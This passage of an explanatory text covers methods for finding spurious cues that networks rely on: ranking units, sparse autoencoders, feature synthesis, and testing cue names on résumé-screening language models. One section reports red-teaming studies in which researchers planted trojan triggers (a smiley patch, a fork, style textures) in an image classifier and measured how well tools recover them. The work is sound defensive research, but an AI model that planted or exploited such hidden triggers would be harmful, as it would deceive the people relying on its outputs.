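The researchers acknowledge that "biases that the LLM does not think to propose will not be tested", and call this limitation inherent to automated hypothesis generation. The language model now does the guessing, but the experimenter still influences it through the prompt. Here the researchers prompted the model for high-level concepts that a biased or dishonest human might pick up on, so the resulting list will tend to resemble human prejudices. This is sensible for hiring and loans, but the list is unlikely to include a pattern that only a network would use.

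### Looking inside the network

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, took their candidates from the units of an image network. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, because units in such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 units, too many to inspect for every class, so they ranked the units by how much each one contributes to the class's score:

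$$\text{importance}_{ij} = \bar{r}_j(i) \times w_{ij}$$

Here r̄ⱼ(i) is the average activation of unit j over the training images that the network puts in class i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects the unit to that class's score. A unit that responds strongly still ranks low if its weight is near zero.

Singla and Feizi took the top five units for each of 232 ImageNet classes, 1,160 in all, and asked paid online workers what each unit responded to. For each unit, the workers saw the five images with the highest activations, heat maps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images altered to raise the activation further. The altered copies help when a heat map is ambiguous. One heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

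Five workers judged each unit. For 160 of the 1,160 units, most of the workers said the unit responded to the background or a separate object instead of the object itself. This included all five units for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

The researchers then used these candidates in an input ablation. For each unit, they took 65 images from the class and added noise to the region that the unit's heat map marked. They then gave the noisy images to an ordinary ResNet-50. This network had correctly classified 95.4% of the original pictures of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered that accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to the bird lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part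 of the object.

This is much stronger evidence than the units alone provide, because it tests the network of interest by changing its input. The fall in accuracy shows that the network is sensitive to that region. But the noise was light enough to leave the water recognisable, so the test doesn't show how well the network would classify a drake standing on grass.

The method can miss cues for several reasons. Singla and Feizi found more spurious units at ranks four and five than at higher ranks, so there are probably others below the cut-off. They also warn that heat maps may fail for cues that have no particular location. Finally, the candidates come from a network trained against adversarial changes, which makes it less likely to use the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in CIFAR-10. This partly explains why its units are easier to interpret, but it also means that such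 patterns are unlikely to appear among the candidates, even if the ordinary network relies on them.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the work to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that 630 of 5,000 pairs of a class and a unit were spurious. They also replaced the noise with a comparison of real photographs. For each class they ranked the images by how strongly the spurious units responded, then compared a network's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking, for example on otters in water and otters on land. All 89 networks they tested did worse overall when the spurious cues were weak, and weak cues tended to hurt accuracy on the same classes across networks. This supports finding candidates in one network and testing them on another. But otters on land may differ from otters in water in other ways, such as posture or distance from the camera, so using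 real photographs brings back the problem of correlated cues.

Wang and colleagues also used the method to find a cue they hadn't expected. Researchers use Celeb-A, a collection of pictures of celebrities, to test whether classifiers of hair colour rely on gender. Some units that were important for hair colour responded to faces instead of hair. The pictures that activated such a unit most seemed to show people of one race, and those that activated it least seemed to show people of another. Wang and colleagues concluded from pictures and heat maps that a classifier may associate brown skin with brown hair. Skin colour is a good candidate, but someone would have to edit the skin colour in pictures to find out how much the output depends on it.

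### Sparse autoencoders as a source of candidates

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as candidates. Researchers therefore use the latents of an SAE instead. A common way to train the SAE is to minimise

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where x holds the units' activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of them, and z holds the activations of the latents. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second keeps most latents inactive. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for.

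SAEs have disappointed many researchers. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers using SAE latents did no better than those using the language model's original activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that several simpler methods detected them better than SAEs did, and that prompting and fine-tuning were better for steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research in response to such results.

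Peng and colleagues argue that these tests all begin with a known concept. An experimenter who already has the name and some labelled examples can train a probe on the original activations. The SAE is at a disadvantage here because its reconstruction loses some of the information in those activations. But someone who doesn't know what to look for can't use a probe this way, and an SAE gives them a list to search.

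Their main evidence comes from two studies. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how much readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model name them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model directly or using standard methods based on words and topics. Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related method to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After the first line, which ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was already active, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". Interventions on the model supported the explanation that it had planned the rhyme.

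The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains these results well, but the evidence about finding a network's cues is limited, because the main study looked for what predicts human readers' behaviour, not what a network relies on. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find which features a hiring model uses, but only as future research. They also accept that SAEs may be useful for known concepts, citing work such as Arad and colleagues' on choosing latents for steering.

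An SAE can also list only what it learned from its training data. In Peng and colleagues' examples, an SAE trained on headlines has latents for cats, protests and Hollywood, while one trained on speeches in the US Congress has latents for the national debt, North Dakota and postal reform. A loan model might respond to a phrase that is rare in the SAE's training texts, and the SAE would be unlikely to learn a latent for it. So an experimenter who chooses the training data is partly guessing where the cue will appear.

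The latents also have no names. To name one, researchers usually give a language model some texts that activate the latent strongly and others that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. A language model then labels whether further texts contain the proposed concept, and the researchers measure how well these labels match the activations. A good match means that the name describes when the latent is active, but the network's output may still not depend on the latent.

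Peng and colleagues reply that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in steering, because researchers can check the candidate afterwards without using the SAE. That is a good answer for false candidates, but it doesn't help when a cue has no latent, because researchers then have no candidate to check.

### Constructing inputs from scratch

All the methods above start from existing data. If none of the images contains a hospital tag, a language model has no tag to notice, and no unit will respond to one. Feature synthesis avoids this by constructing an input that triggers a chosen output. For a patch that should make a classifier answer with class t, the calculation is roughly

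$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\delta}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\log p(t \mid x \text{ with } \tau(\delta))\big] - \lambda R(\delta)$$

Here x is a photograph, τ places the patch δ at a random position with random distortions, and R penalises patches that look like noise. A program starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to raise this quantity. If the finished patch works in many photographs and positions, it probably contains something the network associates with class t.

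The experimenter doesn't have to name a cue, but still has to choose t, and R contains an assumption about what cues look like. Some methods restrict the search further, to pictures that an image generator can produce. This makes the results easier to recognise, but can exclude a cue that the generator doesn't produce. In neuroscience, *XDream* applies the same idea to visual neurons, evolving synthetic images according to how strongly a cell responds instead of using a fixed set of objects.

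In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues tested how well such pictures help people find a hidden cue. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, each a trigger that made the network give a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley that produced the answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jellybeans or wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that produced the answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images and the objects on 31% to 43%.

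The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools on images that already contained a trigger patch, measuring how well each heat map matched the patch's position. Most of the tools struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines and uses no information about the network. On the project's website, Casper and colleagues add that some tools did better than the edge detector, "but not by much", and single out occlusion as having done well. Occlusion is an input ablation, and this test suited it because the trigger was a compact patch already in the image.

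They then tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones. Each method produced ten pictures per trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. Another group saw the pictures from all nine methods. The averages below come from the published results for each trojan:

| How the method made its pictures | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
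|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the score of the target class directly | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Optimising the pixels of a patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Adjusting an image generator's internal activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Retraining an image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Searching for natural images that act like synthetic ones | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

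The best methods worked well for objects, but their success on a particular trojan was hard to predict. For example, 98% of participants identified the fork from pictures made by adjusting the generator's activations, but only 1% did from pictures made by the retrained generator.

No method worked reliably for style triggers. One such trigger, elephant skin, made the network classify every test image as "ice cream", but only 4% of the people who saw all the pictures identified it. That is well below chance, so the pictures seem to have led people to the wrong options.

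These conditions were easier than real debugging. The researchers knew which class each trojan produced, and when a trojan worked only on one kind of image, they gave the methods images of that kind. Without this information, an engineer with 1,000 classes would have 999,000 ordered pairs of different classes to try. Participants chose the trigger from eight options instead of having to name it. Casper and colleagues point out that planted triggers tend to create strong associations, so naturally occurring faults may be harder to find.

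A later competition asked entrants to identify four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, without the list of options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two others found three, and the last found one. One of the entries that found all four used an improved image generator, which also beat the earlier record of 49% on the original 12 trojans.

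The other complete entry, Nicolson's, started with concepts listed by a language model rather than synthesising pictures. Its method, described in *TextCAVs* (2024), works like TCAV but derives each concept's direction from the concept's name instead of from example images. This worked because the triggers were common objects, and the list needed only to include them.

Both complete entries also came from methods that could compare the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson's automated version looked for concepts that affected only the trojaned network. This is a sensible way to find tampering, but it is less useful for finding a cue learned in ordinary training, because the engineer has no version of the network known not to use it.

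Style triggers remained the hardest in the competition. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques can't interpret these triggers or that people can't recognise them in the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues had similar trouble detecting a blurred background. Heat maps from units may miss cues that have no location. A language model can list "blur" or "sepia", so the first method may do better on such cues if the model has access to the images and someone can edit the property.

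### Testing the name of a discovered cue

All three methods produce a candidate that someone then has to name. A unit that seems to respond to water may respond to ripples or to the colour blue. A synthetic patch that looks like a fork may work because of the fork or because of a fine pattern that the optimisation added. The experimenter can treat the name as a prediction and test it with a new ablation on inputs that were not used to find the candidate.

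Testing on new inputs matters because a search through many candidates will find some that seem relevant only by chance. If none of 10,000 latents is related to a model's decisions, about 500 will pass an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level. The strongest may look impressive on the data the researchers searched, but the apparent relation should disappear on new data.

The experimenter can replace the synthetic fork patch with photographs of real forks. If the network also answers "cicada" for these, the hidden pattern can't be the whole explanation. One of Casper and colleagues' new methods also uses natural images. It finds images whose activations resemble those of a synthetic patch, pastes them into other photographs, and keeps the ones that best fool the network. Because of this selection, a fair test of the name "fork" should use forks that the method didn't choose.

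The experimenter also has to test rival names. Arcuschin and colleagues did this for "fluent Spanish", which might have helped job candidates because the tested model favours people who speak another language or because Spanish suggests an ethnic background. They kept the hiring task and changed only the language. These are the changes in acceptance, in percentage points, over 200 résumés:

| Tested model | Spanish | French | German | Mandarin |
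|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |

If any second language helped equally, the columns would be similar. The researchers conclude that the pattern fits an ethnic or cultural component better than a general preference for languages, but warn against reading too much into it. The differences are small, since 4.5 points is a net change of nine résumés, and no language passed the full test, which corrects for multiple comparisons. The four models also didn't include QwQ-32B, the only model for which the pipeline originally reported the Spanish effect. Employers might also value Spanish more than French or German for practical reasons.

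Arcuschin and colleagues suggest combining different languages with different first names or nationalities, a factorial design like the one for snow and trees. If Spanish matters because it suggests an ethnic background, adding it should make less difference to a résumé whose name already suggests that background. If the skill itself matters, adding Spanish should help about equally whether or not the name suggests that background.
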